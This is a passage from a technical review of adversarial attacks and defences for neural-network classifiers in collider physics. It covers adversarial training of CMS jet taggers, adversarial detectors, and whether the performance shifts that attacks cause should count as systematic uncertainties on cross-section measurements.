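Here too, the penalty weakens the attack far more than the error bars do, and the attack flips hardly more events than ordinary noise does. The result is close to the published 2–3%, but this is weak evidence because the noise level of 0.14 is an assumption. A run with the box constraint alone would show whether the real attack behaves the same way.

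The measured effect of each constraint depends on the order in which the constraints are added. If the error bars already keep every change small, the histograms will hardly change, so a histogram limit added afterwards will seem to have no effect, even though the same limit might stop many attacks if it were added first. One remedy is to test all 16 combinations of the four constraints (error bars, consistent derived features, histograms for each class, and correlations), which is feasible for a network this small. Comparing the full set with each version that lacks one constraint would also show which constraints limit the attack.

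Every combination needs a thorough search, or the test will repeat the mistake that is easy to make with CPGD. A reasonable minimum would be gradient attacks from several starting points, followed by a genetic algorithm on the remaining events. With hard limits, removing one can't make the best possible result worse, because any altered dataset that satisfies the tighter limits also satisfies the looser ones. If the number of flipped events falls when a limit is removed, the search has failed, and the physicist can restart it from the solution found under the tighter limits.

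Each attack should be compared with controls that make random changes drawn from the same error model. A run that applies a few calibration shifts to all events, instead of changing each event separately, would show how much of the damage a single detector fault could cause.

Testing every attack on the same events makes it possible to measure small losses of strength. Suppose an attack flips 250 of the 10,000 test events, and only 200 of those 250 when one more constraint is added. If the two counts came from independent samples, the difference would be 50 ± 21. Because they come from the same events, only the 50 that changed contribute to the uncertainty, and the difference is 50 ± 7. Repeating the training with new starting values, and then with other types of network, would show whether the loss is due to the constraint or is specific to one classifier.

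## Retraining on attacked events and detecting them

Physicists have tried two defences against these attacks. In *adversarial training*, the classifier learns from attacked events with their correct labels. An *adversarial detector* is a second network that learns to tell attacked events from clean ones, so that physicists can discard the events it flags. Both defences reduced the number of decisions that attacks flipped in tests, but most of those tests used attacks designed against the undefended classifier.

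### Training on distorted jets

Stein and colleagues describe their 2022 study as the first to use adversarial training for a jet classifier suited to the Large Hadron Collider. Their network has 184 inputs and classifies jets as bottom, charm or light. They trained and tested it on a public dataset of 11.5 million jets, simulated for the ATLAS detector. Before each update of the network's parameters, they moved the training jets by one signed gradient step with ε = 0.01, calculated from the current parameters. They applied the 25% cap on each change only in the tests.

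Without adversarial training, an attack with a step of 0.05 reduced the share of bottom jets that the network accepted from 73% to 60%, at a threshold that accepts 1% of light jets. Adversarial training barely changed performance on clean jets. The AUC for separating bottom from light jets was 0.946 for both networks, and the AUC for separating charm from light jets was 0.759 with ordinary training and 0.757 with adversarial training. Under attack, performance on charm and light jets fell by 21% for the ordinary network and by 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. Stein and colleagues calculated a new attack for each network, so the 8.2% fall was measured under an attack on the adversarially trained network itself.

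Stein and colleagues think the defence works by flattening the loss around each jet, so that small changes to the jet don't raise it much. In a test with a large step of 0.1, the attack on the ordinary network pushed bottom and light jets in opposite directions. On the defended network, it pushed jets of each kind in either direction about equally often. This is consistent with a flat loss, but also with a loss whose slope at the starting point no longer points toward the harmful changes. Projected gradient descent could be used to distinguish these explanations because it recalculates the slope after each step, but the team left such attacks for later work.

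Other tests provide some evidence that the robustness is real. *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS* (Stein, 2022) reports that the defended network also held up better against Gaussian noise, shifting all inputs up or down together, and attacks made for another network. None of these uses the defended network's gradient, so a misleading gradient can't explain the result.

### From simulated jets to CMS data

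Stein's 2022 talk also applies the method to DeepJet, the CMS jet classifier with more than 600 inputs. The attacks in training and testing both used ε = 0.01, scaled to each feature, and the test attack could not change any input by more than 20%. The table gives the AUC.

| Jets to separate | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
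|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom and light | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Charm and bottom | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.722 | 0.817 |
| Charm and light | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.577 | 0.649 |

Adversarial training lowered AUC on clean jets by 0.003 to 0.013 and roughly halved the damage from the attack. The talk doesn't state whether the attack on the retrained DeepJet used that network's own gradients, as in the earlier study.

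Stein also used real CMS collision data for a test without any attack. The test compared the distribution of the classifier's scores in data and in simulation, for three scores and three samples rich in light, charm or bottom jets. Stein measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used for CONSERVAttack. Adversarial training improved the agreement in seven of the nine comparisons. In the comparison with the largest relative improvement, the divergence fell from 0.000353 to 0.000058, but in another it fell only from 0.0035 to 0.0033. The talk gives no errors on these values.

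Better agreement between data and simulation can mean a worse classifier, since one that gave every jet the same score would agree perfectly. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because DeepJet lost so little performance on clean jets. In one of the two comparisons that got worse, Stein found that the retrained network identified charm jets better in data than in simulation. She also warns that real simulation errors are unlikely to follow the steepest gradient, so the attack can't fully represent them.

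CMS has since adopted adversarial training. According to the thesis *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), this was the first time an adversarially trained network became part of a large detector's official reconstruction software. De Moor (2024) developed a related training method in a thesis on CMS jet classifiers. The CMS Collaboration's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) describes two families of adversarially trained classifiers, RobustParT and UParT.

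It also reports that, at a threshold that lets through 0.1% of other jets, DeepJet accepts 66.7% of bottom jets, RobustParT 68.7%, the graph network ParticleNet 70.6% and the first version of UParT 71.8%. At 1%, RobustParT falls slightly behind DeepJet, with 81.7% against 82.8%. These networks differ in architecture as well as in training, so the figures don't isolate how much adversarial training reduces performance. They do show that a classifier trained this way can still be among the best.

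### Retraining on uncertainty-bounded attacks

Flek and colleagues retrained their three collider classifiers on the original events plus an attacked copy of each. The gap in the table is performance on unaltered events minus performance on attacked ones.

| Task | AUC on unaltered events, before → after retraining | Gap in AUC, before | Gap in AUC, after | Gap in signal efficiency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
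| Top-quark pair or W pair | 0.842 → 0.840 | 0.027 ± 0.001 | −0.006 ± 0.006 | −0.010 ± 0.006 |
| Quark or gluon jet | 0.704 → 0.716 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.002 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.004 |
| Missing energy | 0.668 → 0.660 | 0.010 ± 0.004 | −0.006 ± 0.004 | −0.008 ± 0.004 |

After retraining, every gap is within about two standard errors of zero. But Flek and colleagues made the attacked events only once, using the original classifier, and nobody looked for the retrained network's own weak points. The result shows that retraining protects a network against changes designed to fool the original classifier, which is much easier than resisting a new attack.

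A useful control would be an ordinary network trained from a different starting point and tested on the same attacked events. Its gap would probably also be smaller than the original network's, because the events were changed to fool the original network. Only improvement beyond the control's would be due to retraining.

In two of the three tasks, the retrained network did slightly better on attacked events than on unaltered ones. The differences are too small to be sure of, but they are consistent with a known problem called *label leaking*. An attack that uses the true label moves signal and background in different directions, so the change can reveal the label. Suppose a feature is always a whole number, and the attack lowers it by 0.1 for signal and raises it by 0.1 for background. A network trained on such events can learn that 4.9 means signal and 5.1 means background. The pattern is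 harder to detect in continuous features, but a network may still learn it. Learning it doesn't help on real data, which hasn't been altered according to its label. Stein and colleagues checked for label leaking in their jet classifier and didn't find it.

Flek and colleagues also trained networks on attacked events alone. For top-quark and W pairs, the AUC on unaltered events clearly fell, to 0.824 ± 0.003. In the missing-energy task, the network's signal efficiency was still 0.014 ± 0.005 lower on attacked events than on unaltered ones.

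### Retraining in rounds

Bechtle and colleagues retrained their networks against CONSERVAttack in several rounds, ten for the Higgs task and five for top-quark and W jets. In each round they attacked the training events with new, randomly chosen settings, added the attacked events to those from all earlier rounds, and trained again. Unlike Stein and colleagues, they always attacked the initial network, not the retrained one.

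They tested the retraining with a grey-box attack, using the events made for all ten initial networks. For the Higgs task, the fooling ratio fell from about 0.70 to about 0.20 when averaged over the rounds, and to about 0.15 when they took the best round of each run. The average is the safer figure, because the best round's lower ratio may be partly due to luck.

The fooling ratio also has to be read alongside performance on clean events, because a network that puts every event in the same class has a fooling ratio of zero. Bechtle and colleagues warn that retraining can make a well-trained network worse on clean events, but they give no figure for these networks.

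Bechtle and colleagues chose a grey-box attack partly because they had found it very hard to build networks that withstand white-box attacks. The defended networks may therefore remain vulnerable to an attack that uses their own gradients, and such an attack could produce a ratio above 0.15–0.20.

Attacked events also improved performance on clean events when training data were scarce. Bechtle and colleagues reduced the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, attacked those, added the altered events with their original labels, and trained a new network from scratch. Its AUC on clean test events was about one percentage point higher than before, with an improvement in all ten runs. Randomly altered copies might have helped as much, but the study didn't test them.

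The same effect may explain why the quark–gluon network of Flek and colleagues performed better on unaltered jets after retraining. Its training set of 40,000 jets was the smallest of the three.

### How the detector works

The adversarial detector of Bechtle and colleagues has the same layers as the classifier it protects, but learns to separate clean events from attacked ones. To test it, they passed it the events made for the other networks and removed every attacked event it recognised. The *corrected fooling ratio* counts only the events that fool the classifier and also escape the detector:

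F_corrected = F · (1 − d)

Here F is the original fooling ratio and d is the share of fooling events the detector catches. In the toy dataset with a ring around a central cloud, F was 0.354 and d was 0.568, so F(1 − d) is 0.153.

For the Higgs task, the corrected ratio was between 0.05 and 0.08. If the original ratio was about 0.70, as in the retraining test, the detector caught roughly nine in ten of the fooling events.

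The corrected ratio doesn't count the clean events that the detector wrongly discards, so a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect ratio of zero. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of clean events in the ring dataset and about 20% for top-quark and W jets at strict thresholds. Bechtle and colleagues call the loss of training events negligible, but losing a fifth of the signal would matter in an analysis.

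The ring also shows why the detector misses some attacked events. Many of them end up in the middle of the central cloud, where they look exactly like signal, so the detector can't flag them without also flagging the real signal around them.

### Clean events that look attacked

Some clean events were flagged by more than one detector. Bechtle and colleagues trained ten detectors for top-quark and W jets and counted how often each clean event set one off. If every event had the same chance p of a false alarm in each run, the number flagged exactly k times among N events would be

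E_k = N · C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten runs. More events than expected were flagged two, three or four times. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that some clean events systematically resemble attacked ones.

The excess is real, but it can be explained by the fact that any classifier makes more mistakes on some events than on others. Suppose that half of 10,000 events have a 2% chance of a false alarm from each detector and the other half have 8%. The average is 5%, for which the formula predicts 105 events with exactly three false alarms, but the true expectation is 176. This excess would be highly significant, even though the events differ only in how likely they are to cause a false alarm. If some clean events really had the marks of an attack, most of the ten detectors would probably flag them, but the reported excess is in events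 flagged by only two to four.

Bechtle and colleagues then tested the detectors on real collisions containing a muon, which CMS recorded in 2012. The detectors were trained only on simulated events, but they accepted real events about as often, roughly 80% at thresholds above 0.8. The results varied more from run to run on real data.

This is evidence that real events don't carry the particular marks of CONSERVAttack. Bechtle and colleagues infer that events with these marks can't be the only reason classifiers do worse on real data than on simulation. That conclusion is suitably cautious. The test can't rule out other differences between simulation and data, because a detector trained on one attack may not recognise them.

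### Why one detector succeeds and another guesses

Flek and colleagues also trained a second network to recognise their attacked events, but it failed. For top-quark events, its AUC was 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing. The two results are compatible because the networks had very different tasks.

| | Detector for CONSERVAttack | Second network in the collider study |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each event's change | None | Three assumed standard deviations |
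| Features | 30 or 87 | 12 for top-quark and W pairs |
| Attacked events used in training | Only those that fooled the classifier | All, of which about 97% kept their class |
| Result | Higgs fooling ratio cut to 0.05–0.08 | AUC of 0.495 ± 0.002 |

The attacks differ most obviously in the size of their changes. In the collider study, the attack could change the momentum of a 60 GeV jet by at most 3.6 GeV. If jet momenta have a spread of 40 GeV, even lowering every jet's momentum by 3.6 GeV would give a detector using only this feature an AUC of about 0.525. CONSERVAttack can change an event much more. It can also create combinations of features that never occur in clean data, such as a momentum ratio that doesn't match the two momenta, and a detector that uses all the features together can learn to spot them.

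Bechtle and colleagues made the attack preserve correlations more strictly by using distance correlation instead of Pearson correlation, but their detectors recognised the attacked events about equally well. The number of training events mattered more. Detectors trained on only 2,500 attacked events missed considerably more attacks, and AUC rose as the training set grew. A detector may therefore fail because it had too little training data.

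In theory, small changes can go undetected, especially if the attacker sees the data first. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studied n random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker moves each number up or down by a. If the attacker chooses the directions after seeing the numbers, no test can reliably detect the attack if a is below about 2.2/√(ln n), but a reliable test exists if a is above about 3.1/√(ln n). For 100,000 numbers, these limits are roughly 0.65 and 0.93. If the attacker has to choose the directions in advance, a test can detect changes that shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4) as n grows. For the same sample, n^(−1/4) is about 0.06. These results hold for very large n, so the values are only a guide.

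The attacker in this proof moves the numbers so that other numbers fill the gap each one leaves and the altered sample is again normally distributed. A shift of 3.6 GeV in a spread of 40 GeV is 0.09 standard deviations, far below 0.65. But Smirnov's attacker only has to avoid detection, while an attack on a classifier must also change the classifier's decisions, which leaves a trace.

The top-quark classifier accepted 60.0% of unaltered signal events and 58.0% of attacked ones. If its threshold was the same for both, then simply flagging every event it rejects would separate them with an AUC of

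½ · (1 + 0.420 − 0.400) = 0.51

Using the full score would give a slightly higher AUC, about 0.52 in the bell-curve picture. The second network had the same architecture as the classifier, so it could have represented this score. Its AUC of 0.495 on signal events therefore suggests that its training missed a real difference. The drop in performance from training on attacked events alone also suggests a difference, since events that matched the originals within each class would have been just as good for training.

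The result may have another explanation. Flek and colleagues say in one place that the second network compared signal events, but elsewhere they say the result holds when the classes are combined. If the sample was mixed, an AUC near 0.5 would be unsurprising, because the opposite shifts of signal and background largely cancel. The result would show that the attack is hard to detect without labels, but it would not show that each class is unchanged.

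As a positive control, Flek and colleagues could lower every jet by a known amount, train the second network on those events, and find the smallest shift it can detect. They could also give the network the original classifier's score as an extra input.

### Attacking the defended system

A fair test of a defence requires generating the attack again after the defence is in place. For a retrained classifier, this means calculating the gradients from the retrained network. Stein and colleagues did this in 2022, and the defended network still lost 8.2% of its performance. The near-zero gaps in the collider study may look better only because its attack used gradients from the network before retraining.

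For a classifier with a detector, the attack has to fool both networks. One way is to maximise

J(f(x′), y) − μ · J(d(x′), clean)

where f is the classifier, d is the detector, and μ sets how much the attack cares about staying hidden. The first term rises as the classifier goes wrong, and the second takes away from the total when the detector recognises the event. The detector is a neural network with gradients of its own, so the search is no harder to set up than the original one. The corrected fooling ratio of 0.05–0.08 comes from an attack that took no account of the detector, and a joint attack could well push it up.

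The new attack also needs to search as thoroughly as any other, because the retrained network's gradients may point a short gradient attack in the wrong direction. If the new attack succeeds, the physicist can add its events to the training set and repeat the process until further rounds bring no improvement.

Label leaking requires a different check, which is to test the retrained classifier on attacks that don't use the true label. The physicist can attack the class that the network predicts, as MiniFool does, or use a single rule for signal and background, as the attack network of Nachman and Shimmin does. If the classifier does well only against attacks that used the true label, it has probably learned to infer the label from the attack rather than from the physics.

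## What a successful attack says about a measurement

In their 2026 collider paper, Flek and colleagues argue that changes within the error bars lower a network's signal efficiency by one or two percentage points, and that the usual comparisons of histograms and correlations miss these changes. They conclude that analyses using neural networks have an uncertainty that nobody has counted, the "hidden systematics" of the paper's title. Bechtle and colleagues similarly call the changes made by CONSERVAttack a previously unexplored source of systematic uncertainty.

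Both attacks show that some distortion of simulated events would change a classifier's decisions. The distortion is a source of uncertainty only if it could occur in real data. Barlow's *Systematic Errors*, a guide for particle physicists, reserves "systematic error" for the uncertainty in a known effect, such as a detection efficiency known only approximately. In this usage, an overlooked effect is a mistake, and statistics can help find mistakes but provides no rule for handling them. The two proposals try to quantify mistakes that nobody has found yet.

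### Two ways to use the result

In Flek and colleagues' procedure, the physicist fixes the error bars in advance, without tuning them to strengthen the attack, and then attacks the simulated events. If the attacked sample passes the usual checks, the change in the original network's performance gives an *envelope*, a range within which the performance could vary under the assumed errors. Flek and colleagues call the envelope a conservative estimate but add that it doesn't represent a guaranteed bias in nature, and they expect it to be smaller than the established uncertainties in real applications. They leave its effect on event counts and fits to future work, and don't say how to combine it with other uncertainties.

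Their introduction also suggests a second estimate, the difference between the original network and the retrained one on unaltered events. The two estimates disagree for top-quark pairs, so they evidently measure different things. The attack lowered the signal efficiency by 0.020 ± 0.005, while retraining did not change it significantly (from 0.600 to 0.603).

Bechtle and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether to add an extra uncertainty. The physicist attacks the classifier, trains an adversarial detector, and calculates the corrected fooling ratio. No extra uncertainty is needed if this ratio lies within the known systematic uncertainties and the detector flags similar fractions of real and simulated events. Otherwise, the physicist should look for a physical cause and consider an extra uncertainty only after finding none.

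That order agrees with ordinary practice. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) distinguishes evaluating an uncertainty, where the result goes into the total error, from checking for mistakes, where it doesn't. A variation is an evaluation if the physicist expects an effect and knows how much to vary. An attack meets the first condition, since it searches for an effect, but only partly meets the second, because the error bars set the size of each change but not its direction. It is therefore closer to a check. According to the same guide, even a failed check should be added to the total error only as a last resort. Since a good search nearly always finds some loss of performance, the physicist would also have to decide beforehand how large a loss counts as a failure.

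### A cross-section that comes out too low

A cross-section measures how often a process occurs. Physicists calculate it as

cross-section = (N − B) / (ε · L)

where N is the number of accepted events, B is the estimated background among them, ε is the signal efficiency, and L is the integrated luminosity, which measures how many collisions the accelerator delivered.

Suppose the true cross-section for top-quark pairs is 100 picobarns and L is 1,000 per picobarn, so the collisions produce 100,000 pairs. If real events behaved like the attacked ones, the network would accept 58,000 of them. Using the efficiency of 0.600 from the unattacked simulation, a physicist would calculate 58,000 / (0.600 × 1,000) = 96.7 picobarns, which is 3.3% too low. The same calculation gives errors of 1.6% for the quark–gluon classifier and about 2% for the missing-energy classifier. In a search that finds no signal,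 using an efficiency of 0.600 instead of 0.580 would make the upper limit on the cross-section 3.3% too strict.

Whether 3.3% matters depends on the sample size. If the background is negligible, 3.3% equals the statistical error for about 900 accepted events. It would therefore hardly affect the measurement of a rare process, but would dominate the uncertainty of a measurement with a million events.

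The example assumes that the physicist subtracts the right amount of background. But an attack also pushes background events towards the signal. Flek and colleagues quote both efficiencies at the same background rejection, whereas in a real analysis the threshold is already fixed, so the background acceptance could rise while the signal efficiency falls. Suppose the background acceptance rises from 12.4% to 13.4%, and the physicist still subtracts 12.4%.

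| Background events produced | Events accepted | Background subtracted | Cross-section (picobarns) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58,000 | 0 | 96.7 | −3.3% |
| 100,000 | 71,400 | 12,400 | 98.3 | −1.7% |
| 200,000 | 84,800 | 24,800 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 192,000 | 124,000 | 113.3 | +13.3% |

The same attack can make the result too low, correct or much too high, depending on how much background there is, so an envelope for the efficiency alone does not give the uncertainty on the cross-section.

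### Why a fooling ratio doesn't convert

A fooling ratio can't be converted into an error on the cross-section, because newly accepted events offset newly rejected ones in the efficiency. If the network accepts 6,000 of 10,000 signal events and the attack changes 300 decisions, the cross-section can be anywhere from 5% too low to 5% too high.

The ratio may also count flips at the wrong threshold. Networks usually assign the class at a score of 0.5, but in the bell-curve picture used earlier, the top-quark network reaches its stated background rejection at a score of about 0.65. An event that moves from 0.52 to 0.48 changes class, but an analysis with a threshold of 0.65 rejects it before and after the attack.

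This is a problem for the rule that Bechtle and colleagues propose, because it compares a fooling ratio with systematic uncertainties that usually apply to efficiencies, event counts or cross-sections. Their corrected ratio of 0.05–0.08 for the Higgs task can't be compared directly with an uncertainty of 3% on the efficiency. They don't make the comparison for either of their tasks.

The correction works for background events but not for signal events. If a flaw in the simulation makes real background look like signal, a detector that discards those events helps. But if the flaw makes the classifier reject 5,000 real signal events and the detector recognises 4,500 of them, the corrected count of problem events is 500, even though the analysis has lost all 5,000. For signal, the detector can reveal that something is wrong, but removing the flagged events doesn't reduce the bias.

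A detector trained to recognize attacked events may not be very sensitive to real events that resemble them. Suppose it flags 20% of clean events and 90% of attacked ones. If 1% of real events resembled attacked ones, it would flag 20.7% of the data instead of 20%. Detectors trained from different starting values could easily differ by that much, especially on real data.

### Nature doesn't know the gradient

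The changes in the collider attack depend on whether the event is a top-quark pair and on the direction of the network's gradient, while a detector's random error on a jet depends on neither. This difference matters more for a cross-section than for a single event, because independent errors largely cancel in a count. Suppose 60,000 of 100,000 signal events are accepted, and resolution errors flip 2,400 of the decisions, with each flip equally likely to go either way. The number of accepted events then typically changes by √2,400, or about 49, which is 0.08%. An attack that moves 2,400 events from accepted to rejected reduces the number by 4%.

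Defenders of these methods don't claim that nature behaves like an attacker. Flek and colleagues call their procedure a controlled envelope test and a robustness check. Bechtle and colleagues speak of an upper bound, as Nachman and Shimmin did earlier. They prefer attacks without access to the target network's weights because a simulation's flaws wouldn't depend on those weights either.

The replies are reasonable, but an analysis should treat a stress test differently from a measured uncertainty. If the other systematic uncertainties total 2%, treating the 3.3% shift as one standard deviation raises the total to 3.9%. Treating it as the edge of a flat distribution, with every shift up to 3.3% in either direction equally likely, gives 2.8%. The attack can't show which treatment is right because it doesn't measure how probable each shift is.

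The 3.3% figure is not certain to be an upper bound either. Nachman and Shimmin point out that it is difficult to prove that an attack is maximal, so a successful one gives only "a lower bound for the upper bound". The collider attack's search was short, so the published figure may be too small for a worst case, although it is probably too large for a typical one.

Nachman and Shimmin also say that such attacks would be irrelevant if physicists had a complete model of the uncertainties and it ruled out the changes as unphysical. They argue that no such model exists for high-dimensional data. Their argument is most convincing for the formation of hadrons (particles made of quarks), where physicists usually just compare two simulation programs and treat the difference as the uncertainty. Physicists have a much better model of detector resolution, which sets the limits in the collider attacks.

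No physicist outside the collaboration seems to have published a reply to the two 2026 proposals. The closest thing to an outside view is an older paper by one of the physicists who introduced such attacks to the field. In *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, Nachman (2019) considers a particle of momentum p that the detector measures as p + δp. He writes that other fields might treat δp as an uncertainty, but that in particle physics it isn't one if the simulation models it well. This supports the earlier objection to moving simulated events by their full resolution.

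Nachman also argues that a trained network is a fixed function of its inputs, like the formula for a jet's mass. Nobody assigns an uncertainty to that formula. A badly trained network makes an analysis less precise, but the result is still unbiased if the simulation correctly predicts the distribution of the network's scores. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Flek and colleagues that the uncertainty is intrinsic to neural networks. The inputs are uncertain, and the network determines how much their uncertainty affects the result. For the same reason, their second estimate isn't a bias. The original and retrained networks are different functions, and each could give a correct cross-section with its own efficiency.

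The attacks are still useful despite Nachman's argument. He says that physicists should include the uncertainties of all the inputs and their correlations, but concedes that the full matrix of these is often unknown and impractically large. An attack can show whether a network is sensitive to the missing part of the matrix, though not how large that part is.

### Counting the same effect twice

An attack may exploit a weakness that the known systematic uncertainties already cover. Suppose the known uncertainties on a cross-section total 4% and the attack shifts it by 3.3%. Adding the two in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives 5.2%. If the attack only exploits a calibration error already included in the 4%, this sum counts the error twice, and the total should stay at 4%.

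The rule that Bechtle and colleagues propose avoids this mistake but risks the opposite one. If it compared shifts in the cross-section instead of fooling ratios, it would add no uncertainty here, because the 3.3% shift is smaller than the known uncertainty of 4%. They assume that the known uncertainties already cover a smaller effect, but two errors of similar size can have different causes. If the attack has found a real flaw unrelated to the known sources, the total uncertainty should be 5.2%, and the rule would leave it at 4%.

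To tell which case applies, the physicist would have to compare the attack's changes with those that known errors would cause, as with MiniFool, because comparing sizes isn't enough. If a combination of known variations reproduced most of the shift, there would be no reason to add it again. If none did, the unexplained part would be worth investigating, although it could still be an artefact of letting every event change separately.

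### Measuring the efficiency in data

The cross-section in the example was wrong because the physicist took the efficiency from simulation. Physicists can sometimes measure the efficiency instead. If they can select 10,000 real top-quark pairs without using the network's inputs, and the network accepts 5,800 of them, they can use 0.580 in the formula. This removes the 3.3% bias, whatever caused it, but adds a statistical uncertainty of 0.9% from the calibration.

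The calibration sample has to resemble the events in the measurement. For example, top-quark pairs that produce an electron and a muon are fairly easy to select, but they usually have fewer jets than the one-lepton events that this network classifies. An efficiency measured on the electron-muon events might not apply to the one-lepton events, and the correction for the difference would again come from simulation.

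For many searches, no suitable sample exists. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) notes that one way of training classifiers on real data instead of simulation fails if a class is a hypothetical particle that may not be in the data. Physicists can't measure the efficiency for such a particle either. Similarly, the IceCube search had no separate sample of tau neutrinos from space on which to test the network. An attack is most useful in these cases, where physicists can't replace its assumptions with a measurement.

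### Varying the uncertainties that physicists know

The standard alternative to an attack is to describe each known source of error by a *nuisance parameter*, a number whose true value is unknown and which the physicist needs only in order to measure something else. In the basic method Barlow describes, the physicist simulates events with the parameter at its best value and at one standard deviation above and below it, and repeats the analysis each time. If raising the jet energy scale by one standard deviation changes the efficiency from 0.600 to 0.606, this source adds a 1% uncertainty to the cross-section.

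With the parameters, physicists also know which errors are correlated. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) explains that a common source is fully correlated among all the quantities it affects, while independent sources are uncorrelated. Suppose physicists measure two cross-sections with the same network and divide one by the other. A calibration error that lowers both by 3.3% cancels in the ratio. If the two errors are independent, the ratio has an uncertainty of 4.7%. Attacking each measurement gives two shifts of 3.3% but not how they are correlated, so the uncertainty on the ratio could be anything between 0 and 4.7%, or larger if the errors have opposite signs.

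Nuisance parameters cover only the listed sources of uncertainty, and some of those entries are little more than conventions. Barlow notes that repeating a truncated theoretical calculation always gives the same answer, so its error has no spread to measure. Englert and colleagues say that physicists estimate such errors by varying certain scales in the calculation over a range set by ad hoc consensus.

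### Training a network to ignore them

Englert and colleagues trained their classifier to ignore these scale variations. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, show how such training can hide an uncertainty instead of removing it. They trained a network with seven inputs to distinguish W boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets, using events from the simulation program Pythia. At a signal efficiency of 10%, the background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and a second program, Herwig. They then trained another network with an adversary, which was trained to identify which program had produced an event based on the classifier's score. The difference fell to about 20%, but the classifier performed somewhat worse.

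A physicist with only these two programs would conclude that the uncertainty had halved. But Ghosh and Nachman also had events from a third program, Sherpa, and the difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same for both networks. The training had reduced the difference that physicists use to estimate the uncertainty, while the network remained just as sensitive to other changes in the simulation.

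Ghosh and Nachman found the same problem with a continuous variation. A second classifier separated events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. The nominal simulation used a leading-order calculation, which keeps only the first term of a series, and the usual uncertainty came from varying a scale in that calculation. Adversarial training reduced the sensitivity to the scale by a factor of two or more and roughly halved the background rejection. But the difference from a more accurate calculation, which includes the next term, stayed about the same or grew. Ghosh and Nachman advise against training classifiers to be insensitive to theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of parameters.

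The warning also applies to retraining on attacked events. If an analysis estimated its uncertainty from the gap between unaltered and attacked events, retraining would shrink the stated uncertainty even if the network remained sensitive to a different flaw.

Nachman's guide recommends almost the opposite, giving the network the nuisance parameter as an extra input. The network can then learn the best classification for each value of the parameter, and the final fit can use the data to narrow down the value. This keeps useful information, but it too works only for sources of uncertainty that physicists have already described.

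### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* doesn't need a named cause for every error. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a search for the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in an *ambiguity set*, which contains all the distributions consistent with what is known. For a classifier f with parameters θ, this means solving

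min over θ of [ max over Q in the set of the average loss J(f_θ(x), y) under Q ]

An attack on a finished network addresses only the inner maximum, and adversarial training addresses both parts approximately.

Unlike attacks, the method comes with a guarantee. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the loss on new data stays below the calculated worst case whenever the set contains the true distribution. The sets in that paper contain every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance is the smallest average distance that events must move to turn one distribution into another. However, the guarantee requires the true worst case, which a gradient search may not find for a deep network. It also covers only the average loss, which, like a fooling ratio, doesn't translate directly into a cross-section.

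Bechtle and colleagues object that most such sets include distributions that physicists would spot at once, because the distributions need not preserve histograms or correlations. That is a fair criticism of the usual sets, but physicists could choose others. A set that is too small may leave out the real detector, and one that is too large gives a worst case too bad to be useful.

The choice of set also determines whether an attack measures an ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that three independent calibration errors would change a cross-section by g₁ = 1.0%, g₂ = 0.5% and g₃ = 0.3% at one standard deviation each. An attacker chooses how many standard deviations θₖ to apply from each source, with the same choice for all events and a total budget of Σ θₖ² ≤ 1. For small errors, the largest possible shift is

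max Σ θₖ gₖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + g₃²) = 1.2%

This is exactly the uncertainty physicists get by adding the three effects in the usual way. So a worst-case search can reproduce a standard systematic uncertainty if the attacker must use the same few errors for every event. The collider attack gives every event its own errors and lets them depend on the true label, so its 3.3% can't be interpreted as a standard systematic uncertainty.

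A more useful attack could use the same search to maximise the shift in the cross-section, including the effect of the background, while allowing only distortions that follow one rule for all events. It would include known calibration errors at their measured sizes. To look for unknown flaws, the physicist could add smooth distortions of the simulation, limited by how well the simulation agrees with data in control regions. The shift from known errors would give an ordinary uncertainty, and any large additional shift would point to a specific distortion to look for in the data.
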